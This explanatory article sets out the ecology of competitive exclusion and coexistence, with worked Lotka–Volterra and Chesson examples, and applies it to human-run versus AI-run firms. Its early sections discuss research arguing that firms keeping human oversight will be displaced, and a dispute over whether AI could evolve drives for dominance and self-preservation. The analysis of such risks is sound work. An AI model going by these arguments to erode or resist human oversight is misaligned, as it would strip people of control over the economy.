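# Competitive exclusion and ecological coexistence as analogies for human-run and AI-run organizations

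## What competitive exclusion claims and why it is applied to AI-run organizations

Competitive exclusion is the elimination of one competitor by another that depends on the same limiting resource in the same way. Ecologists use the idea to explain why some similar species live side by side while others do not. The same question arises when two kinds of firm compete for the same customers. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make the decisions in a few small shops, and some researchers expect firms that keep people in charge to lose to firms that do not. Whether human-run firms must lose or could survive alongside AI-run firms, as many competing species do, depends on conditions that ecologists have studied for about a century.

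### The principle and its name

The American biologist Garrett Hardin gave the principle its best-known wording: "Complete competitors cannot coexist." *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) states that if two populations that do not interbreed occupy the same niche in the same territory, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually displace the other completely. Hardin called this the weak form because it leaves open whether the growth rates really differ. In practice, ecologists assume that they do, reasoning that no two natural processes run at precisely equal rates.

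Hardin illustrated the arithmetic with an imaginary savings bank that has two depositors, one earning 2 percent compound interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever the two accounts together reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, drawn from both in proportion to their balances. These withdrawals don't change the ratio between the accounts, but the interest shifts it slightly toward the second depositor every year, so he ends up with everything. The limit on the accounts represents the finite food and shelter in an environment, and the interest represents reproduction.

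The principle predicts that one competitor will eventually displace the other, but not how long this will take. At Hardin's interest rates of 2 and 2.01 percent, two accounts that began equal would need about 47,000 years to reach a ratio of 100 to 1. At 2 and 10 percent, they would need about 61 years. Hardin was thinking of geological time, in which 47,000 years is short. A firm operates on a much shorter timescale, so the size of the difference in growth rates matters a great deal.

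Hardin also held that no experiment could refute the principle by itself. When two similar species continue to coexist, ecologists conclude that they must differ in some unnoticed way and look for the difference. He compared the principle to Newton's first law, which describes a body free of all forces, though no such body exists, and which physicists can test only as part of a larger theory. *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), a reply published in *Science* that August, found little justification for believing the principle as usually formulated and warned that a trite maxim could lead people to neglect important evidence. The warning also applies to firms, because a believer in the principle can explain either outcome afterward, by saying that human-run firms survived because they served a different need or closed because they served the same one. The outcome is informative only if he establishes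 beforehand whether the needs differ.

Many people call the principle Gause's law, after Georgy Gause, the Soviet biologist who grew competing microorganisms together in the early 1930s. Hardin credits the name mostly to David Lack, an English ornithologist. Lack had believed that the beak differences among Galápagos finches had little to do with food. Gause's 1934 book changed his mind, and he began writing of "Gause's contention" and later of "Gause's principle". Gause himself drew no general law from his experiments, and he credited the theory to Vito Volterra and Alfred Lotka, who had published the mathematics in 1926 and 1932. The American naturalist Joseph Grinnell had already stated in 1904 that when two species in one region have roughly the same food habits, one will crowd out the other.

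Hardin suspected that economists might have discovered the exclusion principle before ecologists did. He cited the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who in 1883 considered two merchants selling identical goods and objected that nothing stops their prices from falling, since whichever merchant undercuts the other takes all the business. Hardin saw much of commercial life as an effort to prevent exclusion. Competitors form cartels, press for laws that restrain price-cutting or bring out a slightly different product, and legislatures pass laws against monopoly. He offered these as illustrations and gave no data on firms, but he had already extended the principle from species to businesses in its founding statement.

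### Niche, limiting resource and growth when rare

A limiting resource is one whose scarcity holds back a population's growth, such as food for a species or customers' spending for a firm. A niche is the set of conditions and resources a population needs, together with its effects on them. Pocheville's *The Ecological Niche* (2015) traces how ecologists shifted from treating the niche as a fixed place in nature that exists before any species arrives to treating it as something that competition helps to explain.

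In a town where people buy coffee from takeaway carts and sit-down cafés, the limiting resource is the money townspeople spend on coffee. Carts need commuters in a hurry, while cafés need people with an hour to spare. Each cup one cart sells leaves less for the next cart. If cafés fill the town and a single cart arrives, it earns well from commuters whom the cafés serve badly, and more carts follow. If carts fill the town and a single café opens, everyone who wants to sit down goes there.

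Each kind of business does well when it is scarce, and ecologists look for this pattern when they ask whether coexistence is stable. Their test is growth when rare, which requires that each competitor increase when it is scarce and the other is established. Both must pass. If townspeople cared only about price and carts were cheaper, a cart would still prosper among cafés, but a lone café among carts would have no customers of its own, and the cafés would eventually disappear. The entomologist A. J. Nicholson, whom Hardin quotes, stated the core of this idea in 1933 when he wrote that species can coexist steadily only if each has some advantage over the others with respect to some factor that controls its numbers.

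### Human-run and AI-run organizations

An organization is human-run if people make its main decisions, whatever tools they use, and AI-run if AI systems make them, even if people own it or do physical work for it. Shops set up by Andon Labs come close to being AI-run. According to Fortune (2026), a lead AI agent acts as chief executive of each operation, while other agents handle procurement, logistics and messages to customers. At a store in San Francisco, an agent named Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs and whose pay it guarantees. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs describes the arrangement as having no human "decision-makers", though people work in the shop and own the company behind it.

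Most firms are clearly human-run. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. A more detailed survey, which *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) analyzes, found that 66 percent of the firms using AI relied on it solely to augment tasks. Yet 45 percent of them used it in strategy and business development, where firms work out their main decisions. AI use is therefore a poor guide to who controls a firm. A firm whose managers ask an AI system for five plans and choose one is human-run, but that label is doubtful if the managers approve whatever plan comes first.

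Firms can also shift from one type toward the other. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes companies at the leading edge of AI development where people review only a small part of AI agents' work, usually after other AI agents have checked it. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Frank Fagan sees a limit to this shift. He argues that no corporation today eliminates managerial discretion, because circumstances change in ways that nobody can compute in advance. He still expects some routines to run without people, such as a newsletter that software could write, send and bill for indefinitely. The Andon Labs shops fit his account if the whole company is the unit, but fit it less well if each shop is, so an analyst has to choose the unit before counting.

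For firms, "population" can mean all the organizations of one type that compete in a given market. Combined revenue or capacity measures its size better than the number of firms does, since one firm can grow as large as a thousand others. The type persists if its market share does not dwindle toward zero, even as individual firms open and close.

An organization can change from human-run to AI-run, whereas an animal cannot change species. A human-run retailer that hands its purchasing, pricing and hiring to AI agents moves from one population to the other while keeping its name. Human-run organizations could therefore disappear from a market without any company going bankrupt. Any growth rate for the two types has to include these conversions as well as openings, expansions and closures.

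### The argument that human oversight will lose

The question of exclusion comes mainly from research on AI risk. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without AI suddenly seizing power, simply because AI becomes the more competitive alternative in one role after another. In the economic part of the argument, AI systems eventually make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resource allocation. Companies that keep strict human oversight then fall behind those that cede control to AI, and may become uncompetitive. The paper's summary states the general claim with less hedging: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

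In this account, AI has an advantage for several reasons. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employing people means paying minimum wages and social security contributions and meeting safety standards, while AI has few equivalent costs. Once a task seems likely to be automated, firms and workers also stop investing in the human skill, which widens the gap even before automation happens.

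Kulveit and colleagues do not put the economic argument in ecological terms, but if the conclusion is that human-run firms disappear, it requires roughly the same condition as Hardin's principle, that both kinds of firm depend on the same market in the same way. Fagan makes this condition explicit with the example of tax-filing software whose owner nobody can trace. The software would escape tax, undercut its competitors and over time drive out the services with known owners, particularly if the services are identical or customers do not care which they use. Once customers do care, the two kinds of service no longer compete for all of the same spending.

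Competitive exclusion also requires the advantage to last. The assumption that growth rates always differ guarantees some gap, but it does not determine which competitor is ahead or whether the lead will change. Fagan's point about unforeseen circumstances is a reason to doubt that an AI advantage would be permanent, though it applies more strongly to rules fixed in advance than to AI agents that respond to new situations. The cost advantage from lighter regulation looks less secure, since legislatures can change the regulation. Fagan proposes ways to assign owners to untraceable AI so that it cannot undercut rivals by avoiding tax.

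Finally, for exclusion to occur, any advantage that human-run firms gain from becoming rare must be too small to save them. This premise is the easiest to overlook, but without it, an average advantage for AI-run firms isn't enough to eliminate human-run ones. If one customer in twenty insists on dealing with an organization that people run, the last few such organizations have those customers to themselves, and can survive at costs that would ruin them if they had many human-run competitors. The loss of human skills that Kulveit and colleagues describe has the opposite effect. As human-run firms become scarcer, fewer people train for the work, and the remaining firms grow weaker. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between markets.

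Even if human-run organizations could coexist with AI-run ones, much of Kulveit and colleagues' concern would remain. In discussing culture, they describe human creators who persist in niche markets while AI produces most of what people read and watch. An ecologist would call that coexistence, but they call it relative disempowerment, because people would have lost the ability to steer culture as a whole.

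*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete directly with autonomous AI. A firm that uses no AI may well lose to one whose managers use it heavily, but because humans run both firms, that loss would be poor evidence about what happens when AI makes the main decisions.

### Direct uses of the ecological analogy

Some writers have applied ecology directly to humans and AI. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026), a more cautious academic version, draws on mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species, without treating AI as literally another species. It proposes that coexistence is more likely when both sides benefit and neither can shift all its burdens onto others indefinitely. Those are conditions for a lasting partnership, but competitors can coexist without benefiting each other, as the carts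 and cafés do.

*The Limits to AIs*, an informal essay Ugo Bardi wrote with the AI model Claude, applies Gause's law of competitive exclusion to markets as well as organisms. Bardi's examples are the VHS videocassette format, which eliminated Betamax, and Western carmakers, some of which survive in small specialties such as vintage sports cars. He then applies the law to humanity and AI as competitors for land, which people need for farming and AI systems would need for solar panels. Because he considers AI far more efficient, the simple reading of the law is that people would lose their land to solar panels.

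Bardi suggests that humans and AI systems could avoid competitive exclusion by occupying different places. Trees shade out grass wherever both can live, but grass survives above the treeline, where trees cannot grow. He estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the Earth's ice-free land is poor for solar power but decent for people. A panel in orbit receives 1,360 watts per square meter without interruption, against an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. AI systems would therefore move mostly into space and leave the temperate and polar regions to a smaller human population with few minerals.

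The treeline comparison is weaker than it looks, because trees cannot maintain themselves above the line, whereas solar panels in a cloudy country only produce less power, as Bardi acknowledges. People would keep that land only if it were not worth taking for AI systems, and the whole forecast depends on the economics of orbit. Bardi also treats AI models as evolving, because developers copy the ones that perform well and discard the rest. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich dispute the stronger claim that natural selection will give AI systems drives for dominance and self-preservation, and note that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. Bardi assumes no such drives, but as long as people choose which models to copy, the process he describes is more like breeding than a struggle between species. He treats humanity and AI each as a single competitor, so little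 in his essay applies to two firms in one market.

In *What Does an ASI Political Ecology Mean for Human Survival?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user named Sidney suggests that artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far more capable than people, may arise as many specialized agents instead of one system. Modular systems might save energy, for example, and signal delays across the solar system would force distant parts to act on their own. In a comment, Sidney points out that many species of plankton coexist on the same few resources, which seems to defy competitive exclusion, and asks whether people could live among AI agents in the same way.

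Sidney poses this as a question and proposes no mechanism. The plankton show that a short list of shared resources is not enough to predict exclusion. But their coexistence does not guarantee that any particular species will persist, and human-run organizations could still fail to grow when rare in a world with room for thousands of kinds of AI agent.

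## Mathematical theory: when two competitors can coexist

Ecologists turn the growth-when-rare test into inequalities by writing equations for how each population grows and working out what happens to a few newcomers. The simplest version needs four numbers, which measure how strongly each species limits its own growth and its competitor's. More detailed versions explain where those numbers come from, and in a few of them two species can live indefinitely on a single resource.

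### The Lotka–Volterra model

Lotka and Volterra's model of competition tracks the sizes of two populations, N₁ and N₂. The growth rate per individual is

r₁(1 − α₁₁N₁ − α₁₂N₂) for species 1, and

r₂(1 − α₂₂N₂ − α₂₁N₁) for species 2.

Here r is the rate at which a species grows without crowding, and each α is the fraction of that rate lost with each additional individual. The first subscript identifies the species whose growth is reduced, and the second identifies the species that reduces it. So α₁₂ measures how much one individual of species 2 reduces the growth of species 1, and α₁₁ measures how much one individual of species 1 reduces the growth of its own species.

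Suppose species 2 has the habitat to itself. It grows until 1 − α₂₂N₂ reaches zero, at a population of 1/α₂₂. A few individuals of species 1 then arrive. There are too few of them to compete noticeably with each other or with the residents, so only the residents limit their growth rate, which is r₁(1 − α₁₂/α₂₂). This is positive if α₁₂ < α₂₂, which means that each member of species 2 harms its own species more than it harms species 1. Reversing the roles gives α₂₁ < α₁₁ as the condition for species 2 to grow when rare, as *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms* (Song, Barabás and Saavedra, 2019) shows. If both inequalities hold, the species coexist.

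Neither condition depends on the growth rates, r₁ and r₂, so these affect how soon the outcome is reached but not whether both species survive. In the Lotka–Volterra model, r also multiplies the crowding terms, so a species that grows fast in an empty habitat also shrinks fast in a crowded one. In Hardin's savings bank, by contrast, the interest rates determined the winner because each withdrawal took the same share of both accounts.

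For example, let each species reach 100 individuals when alone, so that α₁₁ and α₂₂ are both 0.01. Let α₁₂ be 0.006 and α₂₁ be 0.004. Each species harms itself more than it harms the other, and the populations settle at about 53 and 79. Together they number more than 100, because the two species do not get in each other's way completely. There are four possible outcomes in all:

| Species 1 when rare | Species 2 when rare | Outcome |
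|---|---|---|
| Grows (α₁₂ < α₂₂) | Grows (α₂₁ < α₁₁) | Both persist |
| Grows (α₁₂ < α₂₂) | Shrinks (α₂₁ > α₁₁) | Species 1 eliminates species 2 |
| Shrinks (α₁₂ > α₂₂) | Grows (α₂₁ < α₁₁) | Species 2 eliminates species 1 |
| Shrinks (α₁₂ > α₂₂) | Shrinks (α₂₁ > α₁₁) | Whichever establishes first keeps the other out |

The last outcome occurs when each species harms its competitor more than itself, as two plants might if each released a toxin to which it was resistant. If α₁₂ and α₂₁ are both 0.015 in the example, a resident population of 100 of either species makes newcomers of the other decline. The two populations could balance at 40 each, but this equilibrium is unstable. With equal values of r, any small lead grows until only one species remains. Ecologists call this a priority effect. The winner need not be better in any general sense, and the other species would have won if the order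 of arrival had been different.

### Resources and the number of survivors

The α coefficients measure how much competitors harm each other but don't identify the resources they compete for. The ecologist David Tilman built a theory around those resources. Its central quantity is R*, the lowest level of a resource at which a population can maintain itself.

*Chesson's coexistence theory* (Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump, 2018) works through a simple case with one resource. Each individual gains b units of growth for every unit of resource available and loses m to mortality, so its growth rate at resource level R is bR − m. Growth stops when R falls to m/b, the species' R*. A resident population grows until it has drawn the resource down to its own R*. A newcomer can then grow only if its R* is lower.

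Let species 1 have b = 0.5 and m = 0.1, and let species 2 have b = 0.8 and m = 0.24. Their R* values are 0.2 and 0.3. When the resource is plentiful, at a level of 1, species 2 grows at a rate of 0.56 and species 1 at 0.40, so species 2 takes the early lead in an empty habitat. But once species 1 has drawn the resource down to 0.2, species 2 shrinks at a rate of 0.08. If species 2 is the resident, it leaves the resource at 0.3, and species 1 grows at a rate of 0.05. The species that can survive on less wins from any starting point, so an early lead is poor evidence about the final outcome.

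With two resources, both species can survive if each needs less of a different resource. Suppose two plant species need both nitrogen and phosphorus, and whichever is scarcer relative to a plant's needs limits its growth. Plant A needs at least 1 unit of nitrogen and 4 of phosphorus, while plant B needs at least 3 of nitrogen and 2 of phosphorus. When nitrogen is at 3 and phosphorus at 4, both populations hold steady, because phosphorus limits A and nitrogen limits B.

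That balance is stable only if each plant uses proportionately more of the nutrient that limits its own growth. An increase in A then depletes mainly phosphorus, which slows A's growth more than B's. If A instead used up mainly nitrogen, it would slow B's growth more than its own, and whichever plant established first would exclude the other. The balance also depends on how much of each nutrient the soil supplies. In soil so rich in nitrogen that only phosphorus runs short, B excludes A because B can survive on less phosphorus.

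The same reasoning limits how many species can persist. At a steady state, every surviving species must have a growth rate of zero. If L limiting factors determine growth, their levels are L unknowns, and each species adds one equation that those levels must satisfy. With more species than factors, there are more equations than unknowns, so a solution exists only by an exact coincidence. Two species on one resource, for example, would need identical R* values. Barabás and colleagues count as a limiting factor anything that affects population growth and depends on population sizes, which includes predators and refuges as well as food. The number of factors sets only a maximum, so two species on two resources can still fail to coexist, as A and B do in the nitrogen-rich soil.

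A single prey species can act as two resources if one consumer takes mostly young prey and another takes mostly old prey. *Competitive exclusion and coexistence in a model with age-structured resource* (2026) models two competitors that feed on a single resource population whose members differ in age. Both can persist, and the paper treats this as support for the view that competitors need different niches.

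The best-known challenge to this limit is the plankton puzzle that Sidney mentioned. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson posed it in 1961 about the upper water of lakes, which is too well mixed for the species to live apart. One answer is that the limit applies only to steady states, which lakes rarely reach. Robert Armstrong and Richard McGehee showed in 1976 and 1980 that two consumers can coexist on one resource if the populations cycle.

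*Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (Johnson and Hastings, 2022) explains the result with two types of consumer, a gleaner and an opportunist. The gleaner does well on scarce food, but its growth soon levels off as food increases. The opportunist needs more food to survive but benefits more when food is plentiful. Suppose the gleaner's growth rate is R/(1 + R) − 0.5 and the opportunist's is 0.25R − 0.5, where R is the food level. Their R* values are then 1 and 2, so the gleaner wins when the food level is steady.

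But consumers like the gleaner tend to overeat, crash and recover, which makes the food supply swing. If food spends half its time at 0.2 and half at 5, the gleaner's average growth is exactly zero, as it must be for an established population. The average food level is then 2.6, which is enough for a rare opportunist to grow at 0.15. If the opportunist is established instead, food settles at 2, and a rare gleaner grows at about 0.17. Each species therefore increases when it is rare, even though both eat the same food, but the opportunist can do so only because the gleaner makes the food supply swing.

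### Niche overlap and the fitness ratio

Two species may fail to coexist because they harm each other almost as much as they harm themselves, or because one is a far better competitor. The ecologist Peter Chesson separated these two causes. His measure of niche overlap, ρ, compares harm between species with harm within them:

ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁ / α₁₁α₂₂)

It is 0 when the species do not affect each other and 1 when crowding by either species has, on average, as much effect on the other as on itself. His fitness ratio measures the overall competitive advantage of species 1 over species 2:

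κ₁/κ₂ = √(α₂₁α₂₂ / α₁₁α₁₂)

The numerator measures the harm that species 2 suffers from both sources, and the denominator measures the harm that species 1 suffers. A ratio above 1 therefore means that species 1 tolerates crowding better.

The condition for coexistence follows in two steps. Multiplying ρ by κ₁/κ₂ gives α₂₁/α₁₁, which must be less than 1 for species 2 to grow when rare. Dividing ρ by κ₁/κ₂ gives α₁₂/α₂₂, which must be less than 1 for species 1 to do so. Together these require

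ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ.

The left-hand inequality is the test for species 1, and the right-hand one is the test for species 2. In the example with populations of 53 and 79, ρ is 0.49, so the permitted range is 0.49 to 2.04. The ratio κ₁/κ₂ is 0.82, well within that range.

The formula also gives the niche difference, 1 − ρ, that a pair needs for a given competitive gap:

| Advantage of the better competitor | Highest overlap that allows coexistence | Smallest niche difference |
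|---|---|---|
| 1.01 to 1 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 1.1 to 1 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 1.5 to 1 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 2 to 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 5 to 1 | 0.20 | 80% |

A much weaker competitor can therefore survive if it competes with the stronger one for only a small part of what it needs. A nearly equal competitor can survive even if their needs differ only slightly.

A stabilizing mechanism lowers ρ by making a population limit itself more than it limits its competitor. An equalizing mechanism brings the fitness ratio closer to 1 without giving an advantage to whichever population is rare. Chesson's *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000) assigns equalizing mechanisms a supporting role, because they reduce fitness differences that might otherwise overwhelm the stabilizing mechanisms. They cannot produce stable coexistence by themselves, because the fitness ratio must lie strictly between ρ and 1/ρ,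 and both equal 1 when overlap is complete.

Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine (2007), in *A niche for neutrality*, illustrate this with a model of two annual plants that differ in fecundity, the number of offspring each plant would leave without crowding. When each species harms the other as much as itself, fecundities of 9.8 and 10.2 lead to slow exclusion, and 7.2 and 12.8 to fast exclusion. Each year the ratio between the two populations is multiplied by the ratio of their fecundities, as with the accounts in Hardin's bank. If the populations start equal, the weaker species falls to a hundredth of the stronger one's numbers after about 115 years in the slow case and 8 in the fast one. An equalizing mechanism that turned the fast case into the slow one would delay the weaker species' exclusion by about a century but wouldn't prevent it.

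Adler and colleagues then reduce the harm the species do to each other to 55 percent of the harm each does to itself. With fecundities of 8.1 and 11.9, the weaker plant multiplies by 1.16 a year when rare, and both persist. With 7.2 and 12.8, it multiplies by only 0.96 and still disappears. So once some niche difference exists, narrowing the gap in fecundity can decide whether the weaker species survives.

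In this example, the fitness ratio has to be calculated from each fecundity minus one, because a plant must replace itself before its population can grow. That ratio is 11.8 to 6.2, or 1.90, which exceeds the limit of 1.82 set by an overlap of 0.55, so the inequality rules out coexistence. Comparing the fecundities themselves, 12.8 and 7.2, would give a ratio of 1.78 and wrongly suggest that the plants could coexist. Anyone applying the inequality to a new case has to derive the fitness ratio from a model of growth, because an obvious measure of performance can give the wrong answer.

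Even perfectly matched competitors do not coexist stably if their niches overlap completely. Nothing pushes either population up or down, so random births and deaths eventually eliminate one of them. Badali and Zilman (2019), in *Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion*, calculated how long this takes for two equal species. With complete overlap, the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of individuals the habitat supports. With any less overlap, it grows exponentially with that number, so large populations coexist practically indefinitely.

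Small populations get much less protection. Badali and Zilman's rough approximation for the main factor in the waiting time is e raised to the power K(1 − a)/[2(1 + a)], where K is the population the habitat supports and a is the overlap. For K = 100, this factor is about 17 million at an overlap of 0.5 but only 14 at an overlap of 0.9. Raising K to 1,000 restores the protection at an overlap of 0.9.

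### Variation over time

The storage effect lets species coexist by doing well at different times. In one example, a forest has a fixed number of sites, each holding one adult tree. Every year a tenth of the adults die, and seedlings take the empty sites by lottery, so each species wins sites in proportion to its number of seedlings. In half the years, each adult of species A produces ten times as many seedlings as an adult of species B, and in the other half B has the tenfold advantage.

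Suppose B holds nearly every site and A is rare. In a good year for A, nine-tenths of its adults survive, and its seedlings win an average of one new site per adult, so A multiplies by 1.9. In a bad year, its adults mostly survive but its seedlings win almost no new sites, so A multiplies by 0.91. Over one good and one bad year, A grows by 73 percent. The same calculation applies to B when B is rare, so the two species coexist even though they compete for the same space.

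The advantage is large enough to offset a substantial handicap. When rare, A would still grow by 27 percent over the two years if it produced only half as many seedlings every year, but it would shrink if it produced a tenth as many.

Johnson and Hastings list three ingredients of the storage effect. Species must respond differently to the environment. When a species is common, good conditions must bring it more competition. The environment and competition must also interact, so that their combined effect on growth is not just the sum of their separate effects. In the forest, a common species gains little from a good year because its many seedlings compete mainly with one another, whereas a rare species in a good year faces few competitors.

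Surviving adults create the interaction by limiting what a species can lose in a bad year. If every adult died each year, A would multiply by 10 in good years and by 0.1 in bad ones, and would gain nothing overall. The effect depends on the interaction, and long life is one way to produce it. Johnson and Hastings point to models in which the effect arises without a long-lived stage to store a species' gains, although the name suggests that one is always needed.

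Coexistence also depends on how fast the environment changes. Hutchinson suggested that species would coexist if the environment changed on about the same timescale as competitive exclusion. If it changed much more slowly, the inferior species would disappear before conditions favored it, and if it changed much faster, the species would respond only to average conditions. Li and Chesson disputed the claim about slow change in 2016, arguing that the storage effect grows stronger as good and bad periods lengthen. Johnson and Hastings side with Hutchinson, because Li and Chesson's mathematics assumes infinite populations, which can recover from any run of bad years. In the forest, 50 bad years in a row would reduce a rare species to less than 1 percent of its original numbers, and a real population could easily die out in that time.

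Relative nonlinearity can let two species coexist through variation in a resource, as with the gleaner and the opportunist. The species must respond to the resource along differently curved lines, so that fluctuations help one relative to the other. Each species, when common, must also change the amount of variation in the direction that favors its competitor. The gleaner does this if it makes food more variable.

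Whether the gleaner does so depends on the cause of the variation. Johnson and Hastings find that coexistence is possible if the consumers themselves generate cycles. It is also possible if the supply of the resource varies from outside, because the gleaner is less able to damp the swings. But if random shocks affect the resource's own births and deaths, the swings tend to be larger when the resource is more abundant. A common gleaner then keeps the resource scarce and therefore steady, so the opportunist has no advantage when it is rare, and only one species survives. Chesson had judged relative nonlinearity to be a weak aid to coexistence on its own. Johnson and Hastings reply that his conclusion holds only where random shocks of this kind drive the variation. Observing that conditions fluctuate is therefore not enough to show that two species can coexist, because only some fluctuations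 favor the rare species.

### Space and selective enemies

Differences between places can protect a species even if it does badly on average. Suppose a rare species has a growth rate of 0.3 in one half of a landscape and −0.5 in the other. If its members spread evenly, their average growth rate is −0.1 and the species declines. If 80 percent of them live in the good half, the average is 0.14 and the species grows. Barabás and colleagues write the growth rate over the whole landscape as the average local growth rate plus the covariance between how many individuals live in a place and how fast they grow there. Ecologists call this covariance, which is 0.24 in the example, fitness-density covariance or growth-density covariance.

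This term usually helps whichever species is rare only when places differ, the species do best in different places, and enough offspring stay near their parents for numbers to build up where conditions are good. A rare species can then concentrate in its best places without crowding them, as a common species would. If every individual scatters evenly in each generation, the benefit disappears. In a simple model in which a fraction q of individuals stay put, Johnson and Hastings find that the benefit is nearly proportional to the square of q/(1 − q). For the same differences between places, the benefit is therefore roughly 80 times as large when 90 percent stay as when half do.

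Competitors can coexist without permanent differences between places. *Spatiotemporal noise stabilizes unbounded diversity in strongly-competitive communities* (2026) models patches in which conditions vary over both space and time. In one simulation, an invading species has a negative average growth rate throughout. Its numbers fall at first, so a short observation would suggest that it was failing. Its numbers then grow because it accumulates in the patches that suit it at each moment.

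A trade-off between competing and colonizing also gives a rare species somewhere to grow. A poor competitor persists if it reaches newly emptied patches before a better one does. It needs a continuing supply of such patches, so the mechanism fails where nothing ever disturbs the better competitor.

Natural enemies such as predators and diseases can protect rare species if the enemies are selective. In the earlier example, species 1 had an R* of 0.2, species 2 had an R* of 0.3, and species 1 always won. If species 2's mortality falls to 0.17, its R* falls to about 0.21, and species 1 still wins, but more slowly. Now suppose that each species has its own disease, which spreads only when its host is common and then adds 0.05 to the host's mortality. An established population of species 1 now leaves the resource at 0.3 instead of 0.2, so a rare, healthy species 2 can grow. An established species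 2 leaves it at about 0.28, so a rare, healthy species 1 can grow too.

A disease that attacked both species equally, regardless of which was more common, would raise their R* values to 0.3 and 0.28. Species 2 would then exclude species 1. Unselective harm can change which species survives, but in this model it cannot keep both. Coexistence here depends on a specialized enemy whose population grows with its victim's.

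Daniel Janzen and Joseph Connell proposed in the early 1970s that specialized enemies maintain the diversity of tropical trees, a hypothesis that Hülsmann, Chisholm and Hartig review in *Is Variation in Conspecific Negative Density Dependence Driving Tree Diversity Patterns*. Janzen and Connell also thought that enemies gathered near parent trees would strengthen the effect by killing the closest seedlings. Stump and Chesson showed in 2015 that this concentration near parent trees generally weakens coexistence, although the enemies' specialization still promotes it.

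### Are niche differences and fitness differences separate?

Song and colleagues object to applying Chesson's inequality in two steps, first measuring how different two niches are and then how unequal the competitors are, because a single change in a species usually alters both. They use a model by Robert MacArthur in which consumers eat a range of food types, as birds with different bills eat seeds of different sizes. Changing a bird's preferred seed size changes both how much its diet overlaps with its competitor's and how much food it finds.

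Suppose the most abundant seeds have size 0 on some scale, and supply falls off around them along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Each bird takes seeds around its preferred size along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In Song and colleagues' simplest version of the model, birds that prefer sizes 0.5 and 0.6 have an overlap of 0.9975, so they can coexist only if neither has an advantage of more than 0.25 percent. But the bird at 0.5 is closer to the most abundant seeds, which gives it an advantage of 1.1 percent, so it eliminates the other. If the second bird prefers size 1.5 instead, the first bird's advantage rises to 22 percent. But the overlap falls to 0.78, which permits an advantage of up to 28 percent, so both birds survive.

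The same thing happens with almost any trait. If two species differ by a small amount d, the competitive gap between them is proportional to d, but their niche difference is proportional to d². When d is small, d² is much smaller, so the gap exceeds the niche difference and the better competitor excludes the other. Two species avoid this only if they are exactly equivalent, in which case their numbers drift, or if they differ by some minimum amount. In the example with one bird at 0.5 and the other preferring larger seeds, that minimum is about 0.67. This contradicts a common reading of Chesson's inequality, that two nearly identical species could coexist with a tiny niche difference.

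In MacArthur's model, a change in mortality alters the fitness ratio, κ₁/κ₂, without changing the overlap, ρ. But Song and colleagues find that a change in feeding habits alters one without the other only under narrow mathematical conditions, and they conclude that stabilizing and equalizing terms describe the results of ecological processes, not their causes. An analyst who knows only ρ and κ₁/κ₂ can tell whether two species coexist, but not what would happen if one changed its behavior.

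Chesson had maintained that ρ and κ₁/κ₂ can vary independently. *Updates on mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (Chesson, 2018) still presents growth when rare, with its stabilizing and equalizing components, as the basis for understanding coexistence. It names communities of many species and interactions other than competition as the main challenges. Johnson and Hastings deny that Song and colleagues' criticism undermines the framework. They argue that many useful scientific concepts depend on one another, and that ecologists have long known that ρ and κ₁/κ₂ come from the same coefficients. Both sides accept the algebra. The reply defends the inequality as a description of a given pair, but does not address the practical point about prediction.

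Johnson and Hastings also criticize the inequality for covering only two species and only models that resemble Lotka and Volterra's. They find the term "fitness ratio" misleading because fitness in ecology usually means the growth rate of a rare species, which is not what κ₁/κ₂ represents. Barabás and colleagues prefer "competitive advantage". Chesson defends the word "fitness", arguing that κ predicts which species would win if both experienced the same competition. Johnson and Hastings reply that calculating the competition in that hypothetical case requires quantities that nobody could estimate from data.

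For larger communities, Chesson uses different definitions. Stabilization becomes the average of each species' growth rate when rare, adjusted for its sensitivity to competition. A positive average does not guarantee coexistence. In an example from Barabás and colleagues, two species have adjusted rates of 3 and −1, so the average is 1, but the second species still disappears. Song and colleagues prove that these definitions never coincide with ρ and κ₁/κ₂, even for two species, although the same terms are used for both sets of quantities.

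### When growth when rare misleads

Johnson and Hastings regard growth when rare as a reliable sign that two competitors can coexist, provided their growth always slows as their numbers rise. The sign is less reliable with three species, because removing one may cause another to disappear. Barabás and colleagues give an example in which species 1, 2 and 3 coexist stably at densities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.28. To test species 1, an ecologist would remove it and wait for the others to settle, but species 2 and 3 cannot coexist without it. If species 2 wins, species 1 cannot return, and the test wrongly suggests that the three species cannot coexist.

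Invasion tests can also wrongly predict coexistence. In a community that works like rock-paper-scissors, each species can invade the one it beats, so every invasion test gives a positive result. Yet the three populations may swing more and more widely until some die out. Mathematicians have developed stricter tests that consider every possible subset of species, but ecologists have not yet worked out how to combine these with Chesson's separate mechanisms.

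Testing whether each species can grow when rare can also mislead when there are only two species. Some animals cannot find mates or defend themselves in small groups, so their populations shrink below a certain size. Barabás and colleagues describe two such competitors. Neither can grow when rare, but both persist if they start out numerous and nothing reduces either population below its threshold.

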